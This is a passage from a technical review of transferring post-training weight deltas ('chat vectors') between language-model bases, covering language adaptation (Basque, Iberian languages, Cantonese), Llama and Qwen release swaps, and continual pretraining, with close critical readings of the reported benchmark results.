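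GPT-4 wrote the fine-tuning examples, translated the questions, supplied the model answers and graded the replies. If it grades text like its own more highly, this helps the fine-tuned models, which were trained on GPT-4's writing, and makes the chat vector's win more impressive. Still, no person read the replies systematically, which Huang and colleagues list as a limitation.

The larger gap is the missing RLHF baseline. Huang and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the vector can replace RLHF. They also publish no Vicuna score for the adapted base without post-training, so readers can't calculate what share of the post-training gain the vector keeps. The study does establish that the vector can compete with the fine-tuning a small team can afford, and that it also lowers the rates of toxic and unsafe replies.

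### Native speakers' verdict in Basque

In *DIPLomA*, Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025) added the delta from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to Llama-eus, a Llama 3.1 8B base trained further on 531 million words of Basque. For comparison, they fine-tuned both Llama-eus and the official Instruct model on 261,000 machine-translated Basque examples, mixed with English ones at a ratio of 80 to 20. Native speakers marked the replies to 100 Basque instructions as correct or wrong, and a professional translator and lexicographer judged the language separately.

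| Model | Basque instructions followed | Basque language acceptable | English instructions followed (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 15% | 37% | 81% |
| Instruct, fine-tuned on Basque | 45% | 58% | 77% |
| Llama-eus, fine-tuned on Basque | 42% | 76% | 63% |
| Llama-eus + delta | 69% | 79% | 76% |

This is a much clearer improvement than the Chinese one. A lead of 24 points on 100 prompts is too large to attribute to chance, and it came without loss of fluency, even though the donor model wrote poor Basque. In GPT-4o's grading, the delta model followed 72% of the Basque instructions, close to the 81% that its donor, the original Instruct model, followed when the same instructions were in English.

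Measured against the fine-tuned Llama-eus, the delta keeps at least 164% of the gain, and more if the untouched base could follow any instructions. The figure exceeds 100% because fine-tuning on translated examples is much weaker training than Meta's post-training of Llama 3.1 Instruct. Post-training for small languages is usually this limited, which is a good practical argument for the delta, but the result doesn't show how the delta would compare with Meta's full post-training redone in Basque.

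The Basque study also compares GPT-4o's judgments with those of human raters. GPT-4o agreed with the raters on 86% to 94% of the replies, depending on the model, and ranked the four models in the same order, though its scores were 3 to 8 points higher. This is reassuring for the Welsh and Swahili results, for which Sarasua and colleagues relied on GPT-4o alone. Their reported average improvements over "strong baselines", of 50 points in Basque, 63 in Welsh and 51 in Swahili, need some care because the gain depends on the baseline. In Basque, the average over instruction following, language and safety is 48 points above the original Instruct model, which can barely use the language, but only about 26 above either fine-tuned competitor.

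### Why English goes into the training text

Sarasua and colleagues used the full delta (a coefficient of 1). The model card for *Llama-eus-8B-DIPLomA* lists 300 million tokens of English alongside the Basque text. Mixing in some English has become common in language adaptation, and there is reason to expect it to help a chat vector.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained Llama 2 7B on Basque text, once with 20% English mixed in and once without English. The two resulting models predicted Basque text about equally well. After 1,000 steps, though, the model trained without English had moved 15 times as far from its starting weights as the other. It had also lost much of its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. On a language-neutral test of this ability, it scored 20%,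 compared with 45% for the original model and 43% for the model trained with English. Arabic and Indonesian showed the same pattern more weakly.

The leading error in a transfer grows with the distance between the two bases, so the delta should transfer better to a base that has stayed close to the original. That conclusion is an inference, because Elhady and colleagues did not add a chat vector to any of their models. It would fit the success with Basque and the trouble with Chinese-LLaMA, but those two projects differ in many other ways.

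### Four Iberian languages and two model families

Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026), in *Merge and Conquer*, ran the broadest test so far. They adapted Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B separately to Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish, each with about 3.5 billion tokens plus a little English, and combined each adapted base with the official assistant. They measured instruction following with IFEval in each language, using a Basque version that native speakers had revised.

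They combined models in more than one way. Linear merging averages the models using weights that add up to 1, so it can't apply both the post-training and the new language at full strength. Task arithmetic multiplies each of the two changes by a coefficient and adds them to the original base. When both coefficients are 1, this is the chat-vector sum. The scores below are the percentage of individual instructions followed, under the strict count.

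| Model | Basque | Galician | Catalan | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 40.2 | 58.7 | 52.0 | 63.8 |
| Linear merge | 40.0 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 50.7 | 35.0 | 42.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3 8B Instruct | 54.1 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 80.7 |
| Linear merge | 43.4 | 63.1 | 59.5 | 66.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 55.9 | 76.2 | 77.7 | 81.0 |

Valero and colleagues base their main conclusions on linear merging and say that the merged models do not surpass the original assistants at following instructions. For Qwen3 8B, that is true only of the linear merges. Task arithmetic matched or slightly beat the official assistant in all four languages, although most of the gains are within the variation between repeated runs. On Llama, the same method gained 10 points in Basque and lost 24 in Galician. The results do not explain the Galician loss. Continual pretraining had barely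 improved the Llama base in Galician (0.7 points on multiple-choice tests, against 13.3 in Basque), which accounts for the lack of a gain but not for a loss of that size. Qwen3 also improved that little in Galician, and task arithmetic did not harm its performance there.

The choice of method also changes the comparison with retraining. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, had trained a Basque assistant from Llama 3.1 8B, using Basque text and instructions in one run. It scores 46.8 on the Basque IFEval, ahead of the linear merge but behind task arithmetic. On Basque multiple-choice tests, it scores 61.8, task arithmetic 61.5 and the official Llama assistant 49.3. Sainz and colleagues also collected 12,890 preference judgements on their own models from about 1,680 Basque speakers, but they didn't include a chat-vector model.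 Including one would have made this the best human test of a chat vector.

The IFEval scores from Valero and colleagues also can't show whether the problem that Huang and colleagues found in Chinese has gone away. Valero and colleagues dropped the instructions that specify the language of the reply, about 5% of the test, because the versions didn't match across languages. A reply in English could pass many of the remaining checks, such as a word limit or a ban on commas.

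Across the coefficients tested, models generally followed instructions less well as the share of the language-adapted model increased. Task arithmetic failed completely when the coefficient reached about 1.5, and values from 0.5 to just under 1 were usually safe.

### Scaling the language change instead

In *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, Owodunni and Kumar (2025) trained small adapters for Galician, Swahili and Urdu on about 1.2 billion tokens each. They added 0.7 times the resulting weight change to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. In the notation used earlier, this is B + D + 0.7E, which scales down the language change and keeps the post-training at full strength.

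In all three languages, the new models were better than the original assistants at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They scored higher on grade-school mathematics in Swahili and Urdu but lower in Galician, and they scored lower on MMLU questions in Galician and Urdu. None of these tests requires an open-ended reply, so the results are weak evidence for Owodunni and Kumar's claim that the models follow instructions well.

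Llama's tokenizer breaks Urdu script into tiny fragments, which Owodunni and Kumar blame for poor learning. The usual fix is to add Urdu tokens, but that brings back the problem of mismatched vocabularies. *Adapting Chat Language Models* (2024) addresses the same situation with an alternative to the chat vector.

### Cantonese, and the language of reasoning

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the most recent replication, also examined the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. It trained two Qwen3 bases on 784 million tokens about Hong Kong or in Cantonese, a small corpus for this line of research. It then added the matching Qwen3 deltas at full strength and compared the resulting models with the official ones on HKCanto-Eval, a set of multiple-choice tests.

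The 8B model scored 69.5, about 3% above its donor. The 30B model scored 74.4, which is 1.9 points below its donor. Most of that loss came from English MMLU questions, where about 4% of the replies had trouble ending. The 30B model also had less to gain, because continual pretraining had improved its base by only 1.2%, compared with 3.3% for the 8B base.

The donor's language also appeared in the reasoning. Given a grade-school problem in Cantonese, both the official 8B model and the merged one reasoned in Simplified Chinese, which writes two different Cantonese words in the problem the same way. The official 30B model reasoned in Cantonese, and its merged version began in Cantonese but slipped into Mandarin wording. All four models got the right answer, so a multiple-choice benchmark would not have shown which language they reasoned in.

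Cheng and colleagues eventually got the 30B model to reason in Cantonese through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with a reward for using the right language and script. This took nearly 1,500 GPU-hours. The resulting model scored 73.2, which was 1.2 points below the merged checkpoint they had made without any training.

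## Tests between successive releases of the same model family

The language studies mostly compared a transferred model with whatever fine-tuning a small team could manage. Transfer to the next release of a model family can be held to a harder standard, because the developer has already post-trained the new base with its full resources. Cao and colleagues applied the post-training delta of Llama 3 to the Llama 3.1 base at 8B and 70B. Lin and colleagues used only 8B Llama models but transferred deltas in both directions between the older and newer releases. Jindal and colleagues made the same two transfers and also tried a pair of Qwen releases, where the results were much poorer.

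These tests all used dense models from 2024 and early 2025, which process every token with every weight. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so for a delta to transfer, those sub-networks would also need to keep the same roles between releases.

### Llama 3's delta on the Llama 3.1 base

The table gives the 8B scores from Cao and colleagues, sorted by the share of the gain that was kept. Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct serves as a proxy for redoing post-training.

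| Benchmark | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base + Llama 3 delta | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP EvalPlus (short programs) | 70.6 | 59.3 | 73.3 | 70.4 | 126% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8 | 6.3 | 30.6 | 29.7 | 104% |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 32.3 | 72.3 | 71.5 | 102% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 82.1 | 65.3 | 82.8 | 83.7 | 95% |
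| HumanEval (short programs) | 62.2 | 27.4 | 64.6 | 69.5 | 88% |
| MGSM (word problems in several languages) | 60.9 | 4.0 | 60.3 | 68.8 | 87% |
| GSM8K | 81.4 | 50.0 | 78.5 | 84.2 | 83% |
| MMLU | 68.5 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 76% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 45.5 | 36.4 | 45.5 | 48.6 | 75% |
| API-Bank (tool use) | 48.9 | 24.8 | 51.9 | 82.1 | 47% |
| MATH | 27.6 | 11.3 | 28.9 | 49.7 | 46% |

Instruction following transferred in full, but the transferred model got less than half of the available gain in tool use and competition mathematics. On BFCL, a second test of tool use, the transferred model scored 60.9 and Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 67.9, but the share of the gain can't be calculated without a base score.

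The 104% on GPQA is less impressive than it looks. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the unmodified base model scored only 6.3%. Much of the gain must have come from giving answers in a form the scoring program could read. The same is probably true of MGSM.

The abstract's claim that the transferred 70B model reaches "approximately 95%" of Llama 3.1 Instruct's performance does not show this spread. The figure appears to be an average of raw-score ratios, since dividing the transferred model's score by Instruct's on each of the twelve benchmarks and averaging the results gives 94%. The same calculation for the 8B model gives 90%.

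Part of any such ratio reflects the target base model's own ability. Without post-training, the Llama 3.1 70B base reaches 94% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's score on ARC Challenge and averages 53% across the eleven benchmarks that have base scores. The share of the post-training gain that the transfer keeps averages 85% at 8B and 83% at 70B, where it ranges from 65% on MMLU to 97% on GSM8K, so the larger model did no better than the smaller one by this measure.

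### Three groups' scores for the same transfer

The three groups tested the same public models but got different scores. For the Llama 3.1 8B base model, Cao and colleagues report 65.3 on ARC Challenge and 6.3 on GPQA, while Lin and colleagues report 79.2 and 21.9. The assistants' scores are sometimes much closer (49.7 and 50.3 for Llama 3.1 Instruct on MATH), perhaps because the wording of the prompt affects an assistant less than a base model.

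Lin and colleagues followed Meta's published settings where they could. They put eight worked examples in the prompt for GSM8K, four for MATH and none for MMLU, and they averaged the strict and loose scores on IFEval. Jindal and colleagues used five examples for both GSM8K and MMLU and reported IFEval's four scores separately. The share of gain kept compares models within one study, so it should differ less between the two studies than the raw scores do.

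| Share of gain kept, Llama 3 delta on Llama 3.1 8B base | Cao and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Jindal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 102% | 106% | 79–83% |
| GSM8K | 83% | 78% | 91% |
| MATH | 46% | 34% | – |
| ARC Challenge | 95% | 80% | – |
| MMLU | 76% | −28% | 32% |

The three groups' results agree, except on MMLU. All three find that most of the gain on instruction following and grade-school mathematics survives the transfer, and both groups that ran MATH find that most of the gain on it is lost.

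Lin and colleagues also looked at the models' replies. In one GSM8K problem, Liam is 16 and two years ago was twice as old as Vince, and the task is to find Vince's age now. The Llama 3.1 base calculated that Vince had been 7 and gave that as its answer. With the Llama 3.0 delta, the model numbered its steps, added the two years and correctly answered 9. Lin and colleagues describe this as a shift from direct answers to step-by-step reasoning. This slightly overstates the change, since the base also wrote out some steps, but the transferred model's solution is longer and more orderly, which fits the higher scores.

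### Transfer loss or an older recipe

A transferred delta can keep a low share of the gain either because it works less well on the new base than on the old one or because it never contained the missing ability. Cao and colleagues point out that Meta gave Llama 3.1 more comprehensive post-training than Llama 3. Separating the two causes would require running Llama 3's post-training recipe on the Llama 3.1 base. Cao and colleagues work at Meta, which has that recipe, but they used only the public checkpoints.

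The next best evidence comes from moving deltas in both directions, as Lin and colleagues did. Their four assistants cover every pairing of the two bases with the two sets of post-training:

| 8B model | Average of ten benchmarks | MATH | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 49.8 | 28.8 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base + Llama 3.0 delta | 51.2 | 29.9 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.0 base + Llama 3.1 delta | 53.0 | 44.7 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
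| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 55.2 | 50.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

The MATH score depends mainly on which post-training delta is used. With the older post-training, both bases score just under 30. The newer post-training adds 16 points on the old base and 20 on the new one. Averaged over all ten benchmarks, the newer post-training adds 3 to 4 points and the newer base adds 1 to 2.

The loss from the transfer itself looks small. On MATH, Llama 3.0's post-training added 11.5 points to its own base and 10.6 to the Llama 3.1 base, or 92% as much. In the other direction, the Llama 3.1 delta added 31.0 points to its own base and 27.4 to the older one, or 88% as much. So the 34% share on MATH mostly reflects the age of the recipe. This comparison assumes that rerunning Llama 3's recipe on the newer base would have added about as many points as it did on the older one. That seems reasonable because the two bases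 have similar scores, but nobody outside Meta can check it.

The same comparison explains the −28% on MMLU. In this test set-up, Llama 3.0 Instruct scores 1.8 points below its base, and the delta lowered the Llama 3.1 base's score by 1.7 points. The delta therefore had nearly the same harmful effect on both bases.

The IFEval results are harder to explain. The Llama 3.1 base with the older delta scores higher than both official assistants, and Cao and colleagues found the same in their 8B results. Two groups saw this with different scoring, so it's unlikely to be chance, but neither explains it. The effect doesn't appear at 70B, where the transferred model scored 83.9 and Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 87.7.

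### What the regression tests

The additivity test from section 2 isn't enough to determine how much of the available gain transfers. Cao and colleagues predicted each transferred score from the target base's score plus the source pair's gain, and they interpret the regression slope of 0.98 as a loss of only 2%.

That calculation does not use the score of redone post-training. For the 8B model on MATH, the prediction is 11.3 + 27.6 − 10.4 = 28.5, where 10.4 is the score of the Llama 3 base. The transferred model scored 28.9, so this point lies almost exactly on the line, but Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 49.7. On API-Bank, the prediction is 48.4, the transferred model scored 51.9 and Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 82.1. The fit could therefore be perfect, with a slope of 1, even if the transferred model got less than half the gain that redone post-training would give.

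The regression tests whether scores add up across models, so it supports the view that little is lost in the transfer. Even as a test of whether scores add up, it hides some large errors. On IFEval, for example, the formula predicts 58.5 for the same 8B model, which scored 72.3.

### Tülu and OLMo

Tests with Tülu 3 avoid the problem of comparing models with different post-training recipes. The Allen Institute for AI built this assistant on the Llama 3.1 8B base and published the model after each stage of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training (DPO) and reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. Lin and colleagues subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.1 base from those of each published model and added the difference to the Llama 3.0 base. Each resulting model therefore differs from its donor only in its base.

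| Last stage included | GSM8K, Tülu 3 | GSM8K, transferred | MATH, Tülu 3 | MATH, transferred | IFEval, Tülu 3 | IFEval, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.6 | 55.6 | 19.3 | 17.3 | 31.4 | 30.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.2 | 71.8 | 31.6 | 26.3 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Preference training | 84.1 | 81.1 | 42.4 | 38.1 | 81.7 | 82.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.9 | 85.1 | 43.4 | 37.6 | 81.5 | 82.4 |

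The final delta gave the older base 94% of the donor's gain on GSM8K, 84% on MATH and 104% on IFEval. The comparison is with the donor's gain because nobody ran the Tülu recipe on Llama 3.0. The MATH result agrees well with the estimate from Meta's own models that a transfer loses about a tenth of the gain on that benchmark.

The gains from each post-training stage also transfer. On GSM8K, preference training added 7.9 points to Tülu itself and 9.3 to the transferred model, and reinforcement learning then added 3.8 and 4.0. The exception is MATH, where reinforcement learning raised Tülu's score by 1.0 point and lowered the transferred model's by 0.5, though changes that small may be noise. A delta from Tülu 3.1, whose developers used another reinforcement-learning algorithm (GRPO), gave similar scores.

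With OLMo 2 7B, from the same institute, Lin and colleagues added the finished assistant's delta to earlier checkpoints from the model's own pretraining. That pretraining had two phases, a long one on general web text and a short one with more mathematics and science. (Their appendix describes OLMo 2 as developed from Llama 3.1, which must be a mistake, because OLMo 2 had its own pretraining run.)

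Adding the delta to the checkpoint from the end of the web phase raised its IFEval score from 15.7 to 68.3. This 52.6-point gain exactly matched the assistant's gain over its own base. But the checkpoint's GSM8K score rose only from 24.4 to 40.2, compared with 85.3 for OLMo 2 Instruct. The delta could supply instruction following but not the mathematical ability that the base would have gained in the second phase. A checkpoint from the middle of the second phase, which already scored 63.7 on GSM8K, reached 82.8 with the delta.

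This is consistent with the Llama result, where the MATH score followed the delta. The two Llama bases were about equally good at mathematics before post-training, so the delta made most of the difference between them.

The method fails outright on a much earlier OLMo checkpoint, which scored 25.0 on MMLU, the level of guessing. With the delta added, its score fell to 1.4, so it had mostly stopped giving valid answers.

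### Is the transferred model better than the old assistant?

Anyone who has Llama 3's delta also has Llama 3 Instruct, so the transfer is worth doing only if the new base adds something. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, it added very little. Averaged over twelve benchmarks, the transferred 8B model scored 1.0 point higher than Llama 3 Instruct, and the transferred 70B model scored 0.3 points lower. Llama 3.1 Instruct beat Llama 3 Instruct by 7.4 points at 8B and 3.9 at 70B, so nearly all of that improvement depended on the newer post-training.

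Cao and colleagues attribute the transferred model's wins to the better base. But at 70B, the transferred model beats the old assistant on only three of the twelve benchmarks and loses on seven. The benchmarks may miss the new base's improvements, since none of them tests, for example, knowledge of recent events or work with long documents. A user who wants the new base for either of these would need to test for it directly.

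Moving the Llama 3.1 delta back to the Llama 3.0 base improved that base more than Meta's original post-training had, but anyone with the delta could use Llama 3.1 Instruct, which is better still. Lin and colleagues recommend backward transfer when the older base suits a particular use, such as work in one language, better than the new one does.

Jindal and colleagues tried something close to that with DocChat, a Llama 3 8B base that Cerebras fine-tuned to answer questions about documents. DocChat averaged 57.5 over nine general benchmarks. The average rose to 62.1 with the Llama 3 delta and to 63.8 with the Llama 3.1 delta, so the newer post-training again helped more. Instruction-level loose accuracy on IFEval was 38.3 for DocChat alone, 49.6 with the Llama 3 delta and 56.7 with the Llama 3.1 delta. None of the nine benchmarks tests questions about long documents, so it remains unclear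 whether DocChat kept the skill it was fine-tuned for.

### How much of the delta to add

The results so far add the delta at full strength, with a coefficient of 1. Cao and colleagues also tried coefficients from 0.5 to 1.5 when adding Llama 3's delta to the 8B and 70B bases of Llama 3.1. On most benchmarks, the score peaked near 1 and fell slightly and gradually on either side. In the curves they selected for the main text, the models gave sensible replies across the whole range.

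The curves show that scaling the chat vector up or down doesn't help. They don't show that Meta's released post-training is at its best possible setting for each model, as the paper suggests, because a different training run might have produced a better model, as Llama 3.1's own post-training did. A peak near a scale of 1 does suggest that the newer base needs the vector at about the same strength as the base on which Meta trained.

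Between Llama 3 and 3.1, a developer can probably use a coefficient of 1 without tuning it, whereas in language adaptation the choice of coefficient mattered a great deal. However, the flat curve also reflects the limits of the benchmark. If a model scores nearly as well with half of its post-training removed, the benchmark can't measure whatever the removed half did.

### Deltas for medicine and for single languages

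The delta can also come from a specialized model. Cao and colleagues took the delta from Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, which outside developers had fine-tuned from the Llama 3 base, and added it to the Llama 3.1 base.

| Subject | Llama 3 Instruct | Medical model | Medical delta on Llama 3.1 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 74.8 | 88.9 | 84.4 |
| Clinical knowledge | 75.1 | 94.3 | 89.4 |
| College biology | 81.9 | 95.8 | 94.4 |
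| College medicine | 71.7 | 90.8 | 84.4 |
| Medical genetics | 84.0 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| Professional medicine | 77.2 | 93.0 | 90.1 |

The average fell from 93.0 to 89.8, but the new model is still 12 points above Llama 3 Instruct. The transfer therefore kept most of the specialist advantage, though someone who cares only about medical questions would be better off with the original model. There was no medical fine-tune of Llama 3.1 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the available gain the transfer kept. The original model's scores are also remarkably high for its size, given that it gets only 66.9 on MMLU as a whole. Its training data may have contained similar questions, in which case some of what the transfer moved was memorised answers, and the scores are weaker evidence of medical ability.

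General ability mostly rose. MMLU-Pro went from 39.1 to 43.4 and HumanEval from 50.0 to 56.7, while GPQA fell from 33.0 to 29.5. The odd result is again IFEval, which jumped from 52.3 to 75.4, higher than either of Meta's 8B assistants in the same study. Adding up the gains would have predicted 44.6. Cao and colleagues put the general improvement down to the newer base, but that base scores lower on IFEval than the old one, so this can't be the whole story. (They also mixed the medical delta with Llama 3.1's own, which belongs with other combinations of weight changes.)

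Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct separately on about 15,000 examples each of Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish. They then added the three resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is a finished assistant rather than a base model. They tested the results on Global MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU.

| Language | Llama 3.0 Instruct | Llama 3.0 Instruct, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Llama 3.1 Instruct + language delta |
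|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 23.1 | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Sinhala | 23.3 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |
| Turkish | 30.8 | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |

The transfer helped in Malagasy and Turkish but not in Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 Instruct already outperformed the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. Lin and colleagues conclude that an old fine-tune is worth reusing as long as it still beats the new model. Three languages are limited evidence for a general rule, but anyone considering the transfer already has both models and can easily compare them.

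It is less clear how much language ability the deltas transferred. Random guessing scores 25% on these questions, and Llama 3.0 Instruct scored below that in two of the three languages. The Turkish results are also suspicious, because Llama 3.1 Instruct scores 3 points lower than Llama 3.0 Instruct, yet the same delta brings both to 43.2. That pattern would make sense if the fine-tuning had mainly taught the models to handle Turkish multiple-choice questions without examples in the prompt. A test with open-ended replies, like those in the Basque study, would have been more informative. Nobody fine-tuned Llama 3.1 Instruct directly on the same data, so there is also no upper reference point for these gains.

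### Where the transfer mostly failed

Jindal and colleagues swapped deltas between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 at 8B and between Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 at 1.5B. The scores are averages over the nine benchmarks.

| Target base | Base alone | With the other release's delta | Official assistant | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.57 | 62.01 | 64.42 | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.64 | 64.25 | 62.94 | 112% |
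| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 51.24 | 51.35 | 53.65 | 5% |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 48.07 | 48.54 | 49.69 | 29% |

The Llama results match those of the other two groups. The Qwen models' scores barely changed. Their official assistants score only 1.6 to 2.4 points above the bases, so the last column is unstable for them. The IFEval results are clearer. By the loose count of individual instructions, Qwen 2.5's post-training raised its own base by 10.9 points and the Qwen 2 base by 1.4. The Qwen 2 delta lowered the Qwen 2.5 base from 28.2 to 26.5. Jindal and colleagues say that the models with an added delta always performed better than their bases, which is true of these averages but not of every test.

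They attribute the weaker results to size and say it's uncertain whether the method works below 1.5 billion parameters. Size is a possible reason, since the theory in section 2 favours wide networks. But the two Qwen bases may also be much further apart than the two Llama bases, in which case a delta would fail at any size. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the small models are all from Qwen and the large ones all from Llama. Lin and colleagues leave open the effect of such movement in the weights. A first step would be to measure the distance between the two bases in each family, which would take little compute. Swapping deltas between larger models of the same two Qwen releases would test the size explanation directly.

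## Comparisons with adapting the chat model directly

Someone with new text, such as a year of news or a few hundred thousand web pages in Amharic, but no instruction data can update an assistant in two ways. They can train the base model on the text and then add the delta, or train the chat model on the text and then repair any damage the training did to its behaviour as an assistant.

The two routes are closer than they look. With E = T − B again standing for the change that the new text makes to the base, the transferred model is

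M = T + (P − B) = P + E

which is the official chat model plus a change learned on the base. Training the chat model directly gives P + E′, where E′ is the change that the same text makes to the chat model. So the routes differ only in where the training on new text happens. There is some reason to expect E to do less damage. A base model already treats every input as text to continue, so more raw text gives it little reason to unlearn anything. Post-training has moved the chat model away from plain continuation, and training on raw text rewards it for moving back.

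### A billion tokens of news

Jindal and colleagues tried both methods on Llama 3 8B. They scraped about 2 million news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024, chosen to be new to the models, and trained both the base and Instruct models on 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion tokens of them. They then added the Llama 3 delta to each updated base model. In the table, "direct" means the Instruct model trained on the news, and IFEval is the instruction-level loose score. With no new text, both methods give the original Llama 3 Instruct.

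| New text | IFEval, direct | IFEval, base + delta | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, base + delta | Strict GSM8K, direct | Strict GSM8K, base + delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 53.4 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 100M tokens | 45.7 | 57.7 | 69.2 | 74.8 | 65.4 | 46.9 |
| 500M tokens | 45.3 | 56.5 | 68.1 | 73.9 | 59.7 | 55.3 |
| 1B tokens | 41.0 | 57.8 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 55.4 | 49.5 |

Adding the delta did much better than direct training on instruction following. Direct training lowered the Instruct model's IFEval score by 12 points, and more than half of that loss came in the first 100 million tokens. The base model with the delta added scored higher than the official Instruct model at every stage. Across all nine benchmarks, direct training lowered the average from 62.9 to 58.0, while adding the delta gave an average of 63.1.

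The strict GSM8K score gives the opposite result. It counts an answer only if the model puts it after the marker that ends each worked example in the prompt, whereas the other score accepts the last number in the reply. After a billion tokens, the delta model still got 73.2% of the problems right by the looser score, but only 49.5% by the strict one. The gap arose mostly because the model no longer copied the answer format reliably, while its arithmetic had barely worsened.

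The delta itself probably did not cause the gap between the two GSM8K scores. When Jindal and colleagues added it to the Llama 3.1 base without any news training, both scores were 73.8. The news-trained base already had the gap before they added the delta. Its strict score fell from 49.2 to 34.0 after 100 million tokens and had recovered only to 39.0 after a billion, while its other score stayed between 47 and 50. Training on news articles seems to have made the model less likely to imitate the examples in the prompt, and adding the delta did not reverse this. This hardly matters to a person reading the reply, but a program that looks for the answer in a fixed place would miss a third of the correct ones.

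The experiment also includes no questions about the news, so it doesn't show how much the updated models learned from the articles or whether the two routes differed in this. It shows only that the update changed some of the base model's scores and that the delta still worked on the updated base.

### The missing comparison with instruction tuning

Jindal and colleagues list as a finding that training the base model further and then instruction-tuning it preserves both knowledge and instruction following, but their tables include no such run. The closest result is from their transfer of the Llama 3 delta to the Llama 3.1 base. The gap between that model and Meta's own assistant partly reflects newer post-training, so it is weak evidence of what instruction tuning would have added after further training on news.

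They estimate the difference in computation from token counts. They assume that instruction tuning uses 25 million examples of 8,192 tokens each, or 205 billion tokens, and divide this by the 100 million tokens of the smallest news run, which gives a ratio of 2,048. Both cases assume five passes over the data. In a later summary, *Keeping LLMs Aligned Without the Cost* (2025), Jindal writes that traditional instruction tuning needs nearly 2,000 times the computation of the delta approach.

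That ratio compares instruction tuning with continual pretraining, which both approaches need. Adding the delta takes almost no computation, so it saves nearly all the computation that instruction tuning would require. The estimate for instruction tuning also looks high, because few instruction examples fill 8,192 tokens. If the 10 million examples that Jindal and colleagues cite for Llama 3 averaged 1,000 tokens each, the ratio would be 100.

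### Learning an invented biography

Cao and colleagues tested whether new knowledge survives the addition of a delta. They wrote a document of just over a thousand words about an invented neuroscientist, Dr. Fantasy, trained the Llama 3.1 base models on it, and added the post-training delta. They then asked the resulting models 60 questions about the document, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct graded the answers with access to the document.

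| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8B base trained on document + delta | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 70B base trained on document + delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the document | 0.0 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| IFEval | 71.5 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| MMLU | 69.4 | 69.3 | 83.4 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K | 84.4 | 83.0 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 29.2 | 46.7 | 42.6 |
| HumanEval | 69.5 | 60.4 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
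| MGSM | 68.8 | 61.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 67.9 | 56.5 | 75.7 | 71.3 |

Both models learned the material well enough to answer 46 of the 60 questions in conversation. They also kept their ability to follow instructions, with a small, unexplained rise on IFEval like the one after the news training.

The losses on code and tool use are harder to accept because the 8B model was trained for only 125 short steps. If the delta was Llama 3.1's own, as the comparison implies, adding it to the base model without any further training would have produced exactly Llama 3.1 Instruct. The falls of 11 points on BFCL and 9 on HumanEval would then come entirely from those 125 steps and the way their effect combines with the delta. Cao and colleagues suggest that the causes may be imperfect transfer, variation in the test set-up, or the lack of a final phase in which the learning rate falls gradually.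 Variation in the set-up could plausibly explain the smaller differences, since the same paper gives Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 77.9 on BFCL in one table and 75.7 in another, but it is a poor explanation for a fall of 11 points.

The training was also unusually repetitive. Even if each step covered only one 512-token sequence, the 8B model went through the document about 40 times, and many more if each of the eight GPUs processed its own sequence. When asked for Dr. Fantasy's real name, the model gave it and then recited the next few sentences of the document almost word for word. Training repeatedly on one text may distort a model more than a single pass over a varied corpus, so the same losses may not occur in ordinary continual pretraining.

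Cao and colleagues didn't train the Instruct model on the document, so their experiment doesn't show which approach is better. They did test the Instruct models with the document in the prompt, which would be the obvious solution for a single short document. Both sizes answer correctly in the four examples they print. The 70B model trained on the document got one of the same four slightly wrong, adding two words to the title of Dr. Fantasy's dissertation.

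### ElChat

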